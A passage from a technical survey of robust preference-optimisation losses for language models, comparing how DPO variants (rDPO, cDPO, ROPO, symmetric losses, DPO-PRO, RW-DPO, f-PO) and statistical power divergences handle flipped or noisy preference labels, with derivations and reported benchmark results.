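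This robustness comes from the logistic function, not from prospect theory. In the value function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's choices between gambles in 1992, the value of a gain grows as its size to the power 0.88. The value has no upper limit, and the slope falls by only about a quarter for every tenfold increase in the gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced this curve with the logistic function, which has flat tails, because the exponent made training numerically unstable.

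The loss also resembles the hinge as a model of the annotator. It is the absolute error 1 − p, with p = σ(v), which is not a proper loss. If z₀ stays fixed and any majority marks an answer as desirable, the expected loss is therefore lowest as v goes to infinity. The slope flattens as v grows, which slows the approach to that extreme but does not create a finite optimum.

One of their experiments comes close to testing the contradicting tail on its own. They replaced 1 − σ(v) with −log σ(v), the shape of DPO's loss. The two losses give almost the same weight at v = 4, but at v = −4 the replacement gives 0.98 instead of 0.018. After one pass through UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, a Zephyr model trained with the replacement scored 42.5% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 43.2% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), compared with 53.5% and 52.6% with the original loss.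 Scores on a general knowledge test and a programming test changed by only 0.3 points. However, the replacement also doubles the weight at v = 0, and nobody knew which labels in the dataset were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the shape of the loss can greatly affect performance on some tasks, but not that the original loss did better because it ignored mislabelled answers.

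## What if some labels are wrong?

Annotators sometimes click on the wrong answer, and datasets sometimes store the two answers the wrong way round. The simplest model treats these errors as random flips. The annotator chooses as usual, but the record shows the opposite choice with probability ε, which is the same for every pair. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that many studies have found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels, counting ambiguous comparisons as well as mistakes.

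If annotators prefer A with probability P, the share of recorded labels for A is

(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

DPO fits this share instead of P. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) gives the resulting margin as the log-odds of the recorded share. Suppose ε = 0.2. For a pair with a true margin of 1, the true preference is 73%, flips lower the recorded share to 64%, and DPO's best margin falls to 0.57. For a true margin of 4, the share drops from 98% to 79% and the best margin falls to 1.32. The best margin can't exceed 1.39, because the recorded share never exceeds 80%.

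Changing β cannot correct this, because flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. Flips also keep the margins from adding up. If the true margin is 2 for A over B and 2 for B over C, it is 4 for A over C, but the margins implied by the flipped labels are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. So even if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, their labels no longer fit it after random flips. The response that most annotators prefer still gets most of the labels as long as ε is below one half.

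### Building the error rate into the loss

If the developer knows ε, the most direct remedy is to put it into the link and fit by maximum likelihood, which gives the loss

−log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u)).

If ε is the labelling error rate, the implied link is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u). Christiano and colleagues' constant-error rule is the case ε = 0.05. Statisticians have used the same mixture for mislabelled data since at least 1988, when John Copas applied it to logistic regression. Under this link, the gradient weight falls to zero for labels that strongly contradict the model, because a flipped label is then a better explanation than a large change in the model.

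Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, take a different route to the same link. Write f(u) for the DPO loss. Their method, robust DPO or rDPO, uses

[(1 − ε)f(u) − εf(−u)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the correct label has margin u. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct and the loss is as above. With probability ε the label is reversed and u changes sign. When we average over the two cases, the f(−u) terms cancel and the f(u) terms add up to [(1 − ε)² − ε²]f(u)/(1 − 2ε), which equals f(u). The average rDPO loss over the flips therefore equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

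Chowdhury and colleagues object that the mixture loss lacks this property and so introduces bias. The bias affects the value of the loss but not the location of its minimum, because both losses have the same implied link. If ε is correct, both are minimized at the true margin.

They differ greatly in how they treat individual labels. For the log loss, f(−u) = f(u) + u, so rDPO simplifies to

f(u) − εu/(1 − 2ε),

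which is the DPO loss plus a constant push towards agreement with the label. At ε = 0.2, the gradient weight never falls below 1/3. If a model trains on one pair alone and every label favours A, 1,000 steps of the kind described earlier raise the margin to about 335, compared with 6.9 for DPO. The loss has no lower limit, so rDPO depends even more than DPO on early stopping and on parameters shared between pairs.

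The correction also needs more data. For a model whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound under which rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs when no labels are flipped. That factor is 2.8 at ε = 0.2 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

One test of rDPO trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, and pairs with nearly equal scores were dropped. Then 40% of the labels in a training set of 10,000 pairs were flipped. After 1,000 steps on this set, rDPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. With the flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88, SLiC 0.90 and IPO 0.82. The test suits rDPO unusually well, because the classifier makes no errors and every label that contradicts it was flipped deliberately.

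A second test used Anthropic's dialogue data, whose true error rate is unknown. With ε = 0.1, a Llama-2 model with seven billion parameters improved its win rate over the starting model by 51.2% under rDPO and 45.8% under DPO.

### Label smoothing as a brake

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a note in 2023. It treats each label as if it were only 1 − ε certain, a technique known as label smoothing:

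(1 − ε)f(u) + εf(−u) = f(u) + εu.

Where rDPO subtracts a multiple of the margin, cDPO adds one. Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as an upper bound on the mixture loss, using Jensen's inequality, which makes it look like an approximation to the same annotator. But its implied link is

(σ(u) − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

which is steeper than DPO's. At ε = 0.2, a margin of 1 stands for an 89% preference, compared with 73% under DPO, and a margin of 1.39 stands for unanimity. This annotator is more decisive than DPO's, not more error-prone.

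On clean labels, cDPO therefore reaches the same shrunken margins as DPO does when a share ε of the labels are flipped. If the labels really are flipped, cDPO's margins shrink twice. With 20% flips and ε = 0.2, true margins of 1 and 4 become 0.34 and 0.72. Liang and colleagues prove that flips change cDPO's optimum for every ε below one half. At one half, flips have no effect because the model can no longer learn anything from the labels.

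cDPO is good at limiting confidence. When a pair has a single label, DPO has no finite best margin, while cDPO's best margin is log((1 − ε)/ε). The smoothing therefore works much like IPO's target of 1.

The table shows the gradient weights at ε = 0.2.

| Loss | Implied link | u = −4 | u = 0 | u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(u) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Mixture likelihood | ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
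| rDPO | ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u) | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| cDPO | (σ(u) − ε)/(1 − 2ε) | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.18, pulling back |

### When the error rate is misjudged

Developers rarely know ε. The next table gives the best margins when the true flip rate is 20%, whether or not the loss uses that value.

| Loss | Assumed ε | True margin 1 | True margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 0.57 | 1.32 |
| rDPO or mixture | 10% | 0.72 | 1.83 |
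| rDPO or mixture | 20% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| rDPO or mixture | 30% | 1.71 | no finite value |
| cDPO | 20% | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Guessing too low an error rate leaves part of the damage from wrong labels in place. Guessing too high is worse, because a loss that assumes 30% errors can't fit a pair with any finite margin if fewer than 30% of its labels go to the less popular answer. If the true error rate is 20%, this happens to every pair with a true margin above 1.61.

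Allowing for flipped labels can make the fitted parameters less accurate when no labels are flipped. In simulations of that case, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports a relative error in the parameters of 0.162 for DPO, 0.311 for the mixture likelihood and 0.445 for rDPO. The mixture's error is probably lower than rDPO's because the mixture's gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

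One way to choose ε is to try several values and compare the models' accuracy on held-out labels, as Chowdhury and colleagues did on the dialogue data. Uniform flips in the held-out labels don't change the models' order, because the measured accuracy is then ε + (1 − 2ε) times the true accuracy. But the comparison can miss a wrong ε, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model favours, and a wrong ε mainly distorts how strongly the model favours it.

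### Losses that uniform flips cannot mislead

A margin loss is symmetric if f(u) + f(−u) equals a constant K. Examples are the sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(u), and the ramp loss, which falls linearly between margins of −1 and 1 and is flat outside them. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends symmetric losses because they need no estimate of ε.

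The proof takes one line. With flips, the average loss for a correct label with margin u is

(1 − ε)f(u) + εf(−u) = (1 − 2ε)f(u) + εK.

When the flip rate ε is below one half, the loss with flips, summed over a dataset, is the clean loss times a positive number, plus a constant. Both losses therefore rank models in the same order and have the same best model, even when all pairs share parameters.

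The same symmetry destroys information about how strong a preference is. If annotators prefer A with probability P, the expected loss is

P f(u) + (1 − P)(K − f(u)) = (2P − 1)f(u) + (1 − P)K.

If P is above one half, whether 51% or 99%, the expected value of a symmetric loss f is lowest at the margin where f itself is lowest. For the sigmoid loss, this margin is infinite. The formula for the implied link gives one half at every margin where the loss has a slope, so a symmetric loss has no usable link. The hinge loss, which is not symmetric, also has no usable link.

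Nishimori and colleagues argue that the fitted reward only needs to rank all answers correctly. They prove that if it does, the model that maximizes this reward under the KL penalty earns more true reward than the reference model. The guarantee is modest, since a model can beat its reference and still be far from the best available model.

They also consider errors that depend on which answer comes first. If the first answer is better in 80% of pairs and annotators err only on the other 20%, where they are wrong half the time, then randomly reordering the answers gives an average flip rate of 10%. But this flip rate is uniform only if the original position reveals nothing else about the answers. One of their examples, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, fails this condition. This annotator is wrong on every pair where GPT-3.5's answer is better and on no others. Reordering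 cannot spread those errors evenly, and a symmetric loss would learn to prefer the worse answer in each such pair.

Their first experiment used pairs of handwritten digits. Larger digits had higher reward, and the labels contained Bradley-Terry noise. They trained a model on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes and measured how often it identified the larger digit.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
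|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO's) | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged, 1 − u | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

With unlimited data and independent margins, the logistic loss would identify the larger digit at all these flip rates, so its poorer results here probably come from memorising wrong labels over many passes. The unhinged loss is symmetric too, but it did worst on clean labels and only slightly better than the logistic loss with 40% of labels flipped. The ramp and sigmoid losses also have flat tails, which may matter as much as their symmetry.

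The second experiment trained a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for one pass on 20,000 pairs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the sigmoid loss won 63.3% of comparisons with reference answers without added flips and 60.7% with 40% flips, while DPO won 60.3% and 55.5%. More than half of the gap at 40% flips was already there without added flips. Even with the true flip rate, rDPO did about the same as DPO, at 60.4% and 55.2%. All methods used β = 0.1, but the sigmoid loss has half of DPO's slope at zero, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss's shape.

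### ROPO mixes two losses and discards data

ROPO (robust preference optimization), from Liang and colleagues, adds the sigmoid loss to DPO's loss and gives the sigmoid loss α times as much weight, usually with α = 14. The DPO part gives the combined loss a link, but a very flat one, so a margin of 1 corresponds to a preference of only 54%, and a margin of 4 to 82%. Flipped labels shrink ROPO's margins less than DPO's. At a true preference of 73%, flipping 20% of the labels lowers ROPO's best margin by about 24%, from 3.25 to 2.46, and DPO's by 43%.

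ROPO also repeatedly removes the 20% of labels with the highest loss, assuming these are the most likely to be wrong. For any given model, DPO's loss and the sigmoid loss both rise as the margin falls, so they rank the labels identically. Liang and colleagues argue that the sigmoid loss can separate wrong labels from right ones and DPO's loss cannot, but that difference must come from the model that each loss trains. In their test on summaries, flipped labels made up 60% of the labels with the highest loss under ROPO and about 34% under DPO.

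Finally, ROPO replaces discarded pairs by sampling new answers. The table shows the effects of the three components separately for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 compared the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
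| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new answers | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

By these figures, changing the loss contributes more than filtering at both flip rates, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. Without added flips, the new loss alone lowers the score by 1.4 points.

### Errors that depend on the pair

Nishimori and colleagues list the assumption of uniform noise as a limitation of their analysis, since annotators are more likely to confuse similar answers. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) contrast a constant flip rate with labels that follow σ(α × reward gap), where a small α means more errors on every pair, but especially on pairs with similar rewards. They count any label that contradicts the true reward as wrong. Their second model is a Bradley-Terry annotator with a different noise scale, and that scale cannot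 be distinguished from β using the labels, so errors of this kind need no new loss.

Other patterns do damage. Zhu and colleagues compute how wrong labels bias the gradient. For the log loss, f(−u) − f(u) = u, so the bias is the average, over pairs, of the flip rate times the gradient of the correct margin. Flips concentrated on one kind of answer therefore push the model steadily in one direction. Zhu and colleagues respond by weighting individual tokens, because a rejected answer may contain many sound steps.

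Qu and colleagues allow each pair two flip rates, one for each true label, and ask what weights would correct for the flips. If labels for A have weight g⁺ and labels for B have weight g⁻, the best margin is the log-odds of the recorded share plus log(g⁺/g⁻). This equals the true margin only when g⁺/g⁻ is the true odds divided by the recorded odds. If the true margin is 4 and 20% of labels are flipped, a label for A must count 14.6 times as much as a label for B.

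Computing this ratio requires the true preference, which training is meant to find. Qu and colleagues instead use a small network to set the weights from the model's own margins. They train that network to make the model's preferences stable when a prompt is translated into Chinese and back, but stable preferences can still be wrong.

A developer who knows something about how the labels arose can model the flip rate. Luo and colleagues describe two methods for this. Crowd-BT gives each annotator a reliability, and FA-DPO uses logistic regression to predict the flip rate from features of the comparison. The implied link is still ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u), with a different ε for each annotator or comparison. FA-DPO recovers the right answer only if the regression is correctly specified. If annotators often pick the longer answer, for example, the labels alone may not show whether they like length or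 are misled by it.

### Hedging without a model of the errors

Distributionally robust optimisation usually means training for the worst case among distributions close to the observed data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies this idea to a population whose preferences differ from those in the training data, a mismatch that can arise even when every label is correct.

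Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), targets noisy data, including poor answers as well as wrong labels. Its loss, −β′ log(average of p^(1/β′)), equals the lowest value that

average loss + β′ × KL(reweighted data ‖ original data)

can take over all reweightings of the data. A worst-case method would take the highest value, with the penalty subtracted. Dr. DPO is therefore optimistic, trusting the labels that the model already finds plausible. For large β′ it approaches DPO. At β′ = 1 it maximises the average of p over the dataset, which is the same as minimising the sigmoid loss.

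Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do take the worst case, but only over the preference probability of each pair. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), they argue that uncertainty about preferences is unlikely to disappear with more data. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimated probability q and lets an imaginary adversary move it by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ sets the size of the hedge. The adversary always moves it against the model's current belief. Apart from a cap at 0 and 1, this adds to the DPO loss the penalty

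√(ρq(1 − q)) × |u|.

The absolute-value penalty in DPO-PRO can make a pair's best margin exactly zero. At ρ = 0.1, this happens for every pair with q between about 35% and 65%, and a preference of 80% gives a margin of 0.72, compared with 1.39 without the penalty. The implied annotator chooses clearly only when the difference is large. When a pair has a single label, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. DPO-PRO therefore helps only when several people vote on a pair or a model supplies probabilities.

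Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback. They took preference probabilities from a reward model and mixed in the reversed probabilities with weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, then used the same reward model to judge the results. DPO won 29.8%, 28.2% and 21.8% of comparisons, and DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.03 won 31.3%, 27.7% and 23.2%. They report an advantage for DPO-PRO at every noise level, but DPO and Dr. DPO both did better at 0.3. At 0.6 most preferences are wrong, so any method that learns less from them has an advantage.

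### What one label can reveal about an error

Luo and colleagues try to identify the wrong labels. Their method, reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of the recorded label to

wσ(u) + (1 − w)σ(−u).

A weight of 1 gives DPO, a weight of one half makes the label uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. If every label had weight 1 − ε, this would be the mixture likelihood.

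If the weight of every label could change freely, the model could discount any label that contradicted it. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for lowering a weight. The penalty rises steeply at first, which keeps most weights at exactly 1, and then levels off, so that the penalty for fully reversing a label is finite. Training starts with ordinary DPO. The algorithm then divides all margins by a robust measure of their spread, lowers the weights of labels that contradict the model by more than a set amount, trains again with the new weights, and repeats.

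However good the algorithm, a single label contains little evidence about whether it is wrong. Suppose the true margin between two answers is known, and the label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed. The best test declares an error whenever the label contradicts the margin. A faithful label does so with probability σ(−|u|), and a reversed label fails to do so with the same probability. The test is therefore wrong with probability

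1/(1 + e^|u|),

which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 1.8% at a margin of 4. Luo and colleagues prove that this is the lowest error rate any method can achieve.

When errors are rarer, a label that contradicts the margin is weaker evidence of a flip. At a flip rate of 20% and a margin of 1, only 40% of contradicting labels are flips, and the rest are sincere minority choices. At a margin of 4, 93% are flips. At this flip rate, a label is more likely flipped than faithful only if it contradicts a margin of more than 1.39. Finding every flip in a dataset of n labels requires all margins to be roughly log n or larger, which is about 10 for 20,000 labels.

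Luo and colleagues also prove that RW-DPO finds the right direction for the parameters when a fixed share of labels is flipped. The proof assumes a linear model whose margins grow with the amount of data, and an initial fit that already points in nearly the right direction. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover the settings they used for language models.

In simulations that flipped 10% to 40% of labels at random, the average relative error was 0.632 for DPO, 0.406 for rDPO, 0.385 for the mixture likelihood and 0.381 for RW-DPO. Fitting the true labels gave 0.162. RW-DPO's individual weights barely improved on the mixture likelihood when flips were uniform, even though Luo and colleagues tuned every method on clean validation data, which developers seldom have. RW-DPO was much better at locating errors when flips occurred only at margins of at least 3.5, flagging 95% of the flips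 and 0.8% of the clean labels.

The language model test used Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons with three random seeds. A reward model compared each method's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means equal quality. rDPO and cDPO received the true flip rate. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, mixes each label with its reversal according to the margin.

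| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

cDPO did worse than DPO at every flip rate, as its double shrinkage would suggest. rDPO recovered part of the loss, unlike in Nishimori and colleagues' test. RW-DPO stayed above 50% throughout, but probably not because it found the errors. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the clean ones, and at least half of its flags were false alarms. PLC-DPO matched its win rate although its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. Both methods also beat DPO when nobody had added any flips. UltraFeedback may already contain wrong labels, or adjusting the weights may simply restrain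 the model in a useful way.

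## What do power divergences trade between robustness and precision?

Robust statistics can handle wrong labels without estimating how many there are. It keeps the model of the annotator but measures the mismatch between model and data with a divergence other than Kullback-Leibler, so that a few strange observations affect the estimate less. On clean data, the robust estimate is usually less precise, varying more from sample to sample than the maximum likelihood estimate. Most of this work uses one of two families of divergences built on powers of probabilities. One family can avoid the loss of precision, but only with data that preference datasets seldom contain.

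### The Cressie-Read family

Suppose each observation takes one of finitely many values. Let d(x) be the share of the data with value x, and m(x) the probability the model gives it. Noel Cressie and Timothy Read proposed their family in 1984. In the notation of Ghosh (2014), in *Asymptotic Properties of Minimum S-Divergence Estimator for Discrete Models*, it is

1/(λ(λ+1)) × Σ d(x) [ (d(x)/m(x))^λ − 1 ],

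where λ can be any real number, with limits filling the gaps at 0 and −1. The limit at λ = 0 is KL(d ‖ m). Minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood, as Broniatowski and Cao (2018), in *Weighted sampling, Maximum Likelihood and minimum divergence estimators*, show for data of this kind.

The differences between members are easiest to see in the equation that the fitted parameters solve. Let δ(x) = d(x)/m(x) − 1, the Pearson residual, which is the relative excess of observations at x. Setting the derivative of the divergence to zero gives

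Σ A(δ(x)) × (derivative of m(x)) = 0, with A(δ) = ((1+δ)^(λ+1) − 1)/(λ+1).

The function A, called the residual adjustment function, leaves the residual unchanged for maximum likelihood. The table shows what happens to a value that has probability 1% under the model but makes up 10% of the data (δ = 9), and to a value that never appears in the data (δ = −1).

| λ | Divergence | A(9) | A(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
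| 1 | Pearson's chi-squared | 49.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | KL(d ‖ m), maximum likelihood | 9 | −1 |
| −1/2 | Hellinger | 4.3 | −2 |
| −1 | KL(m ‖ d) | 2.3 | −∞ |
| −2 | Neyman's chi-squared | 0.9 | −∞ |

Lower values of λ reduce the effect of unexpected observations but increase the effect of missing ones. When λ is −1 or lower, a single missing value makes the divergence infinite.

### Robustness without a loss of precision

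Lindsay (1994) showed in *Efficiency Versus Robustness* that members of this family such as the Hellinger distance can shrink large residuals without the usual loss of information on clean data, at least in large samples. If the model is correct, the observed shares approach the model's probabilities as the sample grows, so every residual approaches zero. Near zero, A(δ) is approximately δ for any λ, so the estimators all become equivalent to maximum likelihood and have an efficiency of 1. If 10% of the data come from another source, some residuals stay large however big the sample gets, and A shrinks them.

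The influence function does not capture this because it measures the effect of vanishingly little contamination, where A is still close to a straight line. Every member therefore has the same influence function as maximum likelihood, and Lindsay concludes that it is a poor measure of these estimators' robustness. The breakdown point, the share of bad data needed to push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth, is a better measure. Lindsay obtains a breakdown point of 50% for suitable choices of A.

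Basu and Lindsay (1994), in *Minimum Disparity Estimation for Continuous Models*, tested the idea on 50 samples, each with 50 draws from a normal distribution with a true mean of 0. The table compares maximum likelihood with the Hellinger distance, applied after smoothing, and with Huber's estimator, a standard robust method that caps large residuals. For the two robust methods, the table shows settings that gave almost the same error on contaminated data.

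| Estimator | Spread of estimates, clean data | Average estimate, contaminated data |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| Hellinger | 0.147 | 0.15 |
| Huber | 0.162 | 0.15 |

The Hellinger and Huber robust estimates both halve the error from contamination. On clean data, the Hellinger estimate loses about 4% of its efficiency and Huber's loses about 20%.

### One label is not a frequency

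A preference model predicts a separate probability for every pair of answers, and most pairs have one label. The observed share is then 1 for the recorded choice and 0 for the other. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p, the residuals are 1/p − 1 and −1. They don't shrink as the dataset grows, because new labels go to new pairs. Even a perfect model has a residual of 2.7 when an annotator makes a choice that had a 27% chance. The argument for full efficiency depends on residuals approaching zero when the model is right, so it fails here.

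With one label, the Cressie-Read formula reduces to (p^(−λ) − 1)/(λ(λ+1)). Writing q for −λ and dropping a constant factor gives the margin loss

f(u) = (1 − p^q)/q, with p = σ(u).

The family includes several familiar losses. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes −log p, the DPO loss. At q = −1, which is Pearson's chi-squared, it is 1/p − 1 = e^(−u), the exponential loss. Setting q = 1/2 gives the Hellinger distance, and q = 1 gives the sigmoid loss 1 − p.

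The gradient weight is p^q(1 − p), and the formula for the implied link gives

σ((1 − q)u).

The assumed annotator is thus always Bradley-Terry, but the link flattens as q rises and equals one half everywhere at q = 1. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A. If we fit the model to the pooled share, the Hellinger distance is zero at p = 80%. If we fit it to the individual labels, the distance is lowest at a margin of 2.77, where p is 94%. Halving that margin gives the correct preference of 80%, but the lost efficiency cannot be recovered.

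Statisticians met the same difficulty with continuous data, where no two observations are equal and there are no frequencies to compare with the model. *Dual divergence estimators and tests* (2009) describes residual adjustment as natural for models with finitely many outcomes and troublesome for continuous ones. Basu and Lindsay smoothed the data into a curve first. Another remedy rewrites the divergence so that it can use the raw observations directly. *Towards a better understanding of the dual representation of phi divergences* (Al Mohamad, 2019) explains that for many standard models, including the normal, the rewritten version gives exactly the maximum likelihood estimate, so it is no more robust. In an example with 10% of the data centred on 10 and the rest on 0, minimising the true divergence gave a mean of 0, while the rewritten version gave 1. According to Al Mohamad, some earlier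 reports of robustness arose because the computer had rounded the tiny probabilities of extreme outliers to zero, which dropped those outliers from the calculation.

A divergence can therefore lose its robustness or its efficiency when the form of the data changes. Smoothing is hard to apply to preference labels because one would have to decide which pairs of answers are similar enough to share a frequency.

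### f-PO

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, train language models with divergences applied label by label. They describe alignment as matching the trained model to the best model for the reward. With two answers and no reward scores, the target is simply the label, softened to probabilities of 1 − ε and ε. The loss is

(1 − ε) h(p/(1 − ε)) + ε h((1 − p)/ε),

where h is the convex function that defines the divergence. For h(t) = −log t and ε approaching 0, this is DPO. Han and colleagues call that case reverse KL because they write the trained model first, but it is the fitting divergence, not the regulariser.

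The best results came from the α-divergences, in which h depends on t^(1−α). As ε approaches 0, the loss becomes (1 − p^q)/q with q = 1 − α, up to constants. DPO is the limit as α approaches 1. In a sweep on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, α = 0.1 performed best. This gives q = 0.9, so the loss is close to the sigmoid loss and has the nearly flat link σ(0.1u).

The softening matters more here than its size suggests, because it enters the loss as ε^α. At α = 0.1, an ε of 0.001 becomes 0.5. Working out the implied link with the softening included gives

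(σ(αu) − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′), where ε′ = ε^α/(ε^α + (1 − ε)^α).

This is the link of conservative DPO with a flatter slope and a different amount of smoothing, ε′. For ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, ε′ is 33%, and the link is almost a straight line that reaches unanimity at a margin of 6.9. The implied annotator resembles IPO's, with nearly uniform noise. However, the loss levels off for labels that strongly contradict the model, while IPO's loss keeps rising.

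On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 rated the f-PO model's answers above the starting model's 80.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for DPO and 73.0% for EXO, a method that corresponds to α near 0. Han and colleagues took the DPO and EXO figures from an earlier paper. Changing α also changes the slope of the link, so part of the gain may come from effectively using a different β.

In tests on models with seven and eight billion parameters, Han and colleagues used a different margin, taken from SimPO, which replaces the log-ratio to the reference model with the average log-probability per token. In these tests, f-PO beat SimPO by 0.6 to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, after adjusting for answer length. They report the best result over a range of α, which gives f-PO some advantage in a comparison this close.

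*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) uses f-divergences for another purpose. It treats training as estimating the divergence between the distributions of preferred and rejected answers. On this view, KTO estimates the total variation distance between them. The divergence no longer measures how badly the model predicts labels, so the robustness it has when used to fit labels does not carry over.

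### The density power divergence

The second family was designed to work without frequencies. Basu, Harris and colleagues (1998), in *Robust and efficient estimation by minimising a density power divergence*, defined it, for γ > 0, as

Σ [ m(x)^(1+γ) − (1 + 1/γ) d(x) m(x)^γ + (1/γ) d(x)^(1+γ) ].

The divergence approaches KL(d ‖ m) as γ goes to 0, and at γ = 1 it is the sum of squared differences between d and m. The last term does not depend on the model, so training can ignore it. The data then enter only through the middle term, which is an average of m(x)^γ over the observations and can be computed directly from individual observations.

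Write s(x) for the derivative of log m(x) with respect to the parameters. Maximum likelihood sets the average of s over the data to zero. Singh, Mandal and Basu (2020), in *Robust Inference Using the Exponential-Polynomial Divergence*, give the corresponding equation for the density power divergence:

average over the data of m(x)^γ s(x) = Σ m(x)^(1+γ) s(x).

Each observation has a weight of m(x)^γ, so observations that are improbable under the model count for less. The right-hand side is the value the weighted average would have if the model were correct, and subtracting it keeps the weighting from biasing the estimate. For a normal distribution, an observation four standard deviations from the mean has 45% of the weight of one at the centre when γ = 0.1, and 2% when γ = 0.5.

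Unlike the Cressie-Read estimators on counts, this estimator always discards some information when the data are clean. *Density Power Downweighting and Robust Inference* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) gives a general formula for the estimator's variance. The table applies that formula to the means of a normal and an exponential distribution.

| γ | Efficiency, normal mean | Efficiency, exponential mean |
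|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| 0.25 | 94.1% | 85.8% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 50.9% |

Small values of γ lose little precision, which explains much of the method's popularity. But the loss depends on the model, so efficiencies for a normal mean are a poor guide to the loss with preference labels.

### The γ-divergence

A close relative puts a logarithm around each of the three sums:

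log Σ m^(1+γ) − (1 + 1/γ) log Σ d m^γ + (1/γ) log Σ d^(1+γ).

The γ-divergence is a rescaled version of what *Statistical Inference based on Bridge Divergences* (Kuchibhotla, Mukherjee and Basu, 2017) calls the logarithmic density power divergence. Its weights are the same powers m(x)^γ, divided by their total so they add up to 1.

Statisticians disagree about which version is better. Kuchibhotla and colleagues recount that M. C. Jones and co-authors weakly preferred the version without logarithms, while Hironori Fujisawa and Shinto Eguchi found that the γ-divergence had less bias under heavy contamination. Another group saw no particular advantage in simulations. Kuchibhotla and colleagues largely confirm the lower bias, but the good estimate is usually a local minimum, and the global minimum can be spurious. Anyone who uses the method therefore needs a rule for choosing among several solutions.

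For preference labels, the position of the logarithm decides everything. If we apply the γ-divergence to one label at a time, the logarithm cancels the power and the loss becomes

−log σ((1 + γ)u),

which is DPO with a larger β and no added robustness. The robust version for regression first divides p^γ by (p^(1+γ) + (1 − p)^(1+γ))^(γ/(1+γ)), averages the result over the dataset, and only then takes the logarithm. The quantity inside the average simplifies to σ((1 + γ)u)^(γ/(1+γ)). This is Dr. DPO's loss, with β′ = (1 + γ)/γ and β multiplied by 1 + γ.

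The γ-divergence is also related to the Cressie-Read family. Minimising the negative logarithm of an average of p^q selects the same model as minimising the average of (1 − p^q)/q. When applied to single labels, the Hellinger distance is therefore equivalent to the γ-divergence with γ = 1, apart from the scale of the margin.

### The density power loss for one label

Let p again be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. There are only two outcomes, so the density power divergence becomes

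f(u) = p^(1+γ) + (1 − p)^(1+γ) − (1 + 1/γ) p^γ,

up to a constant. The last term is the Cressie-Read loss with q = γ, multiplied by 1 + γ and shifted. The first two terms do not depend on which answer won. They are smallest at p = 1/2, so they penalise confidence in either direction, and this corrects the bias that made the Hellinger loss predict 94% when the truth was 80%.

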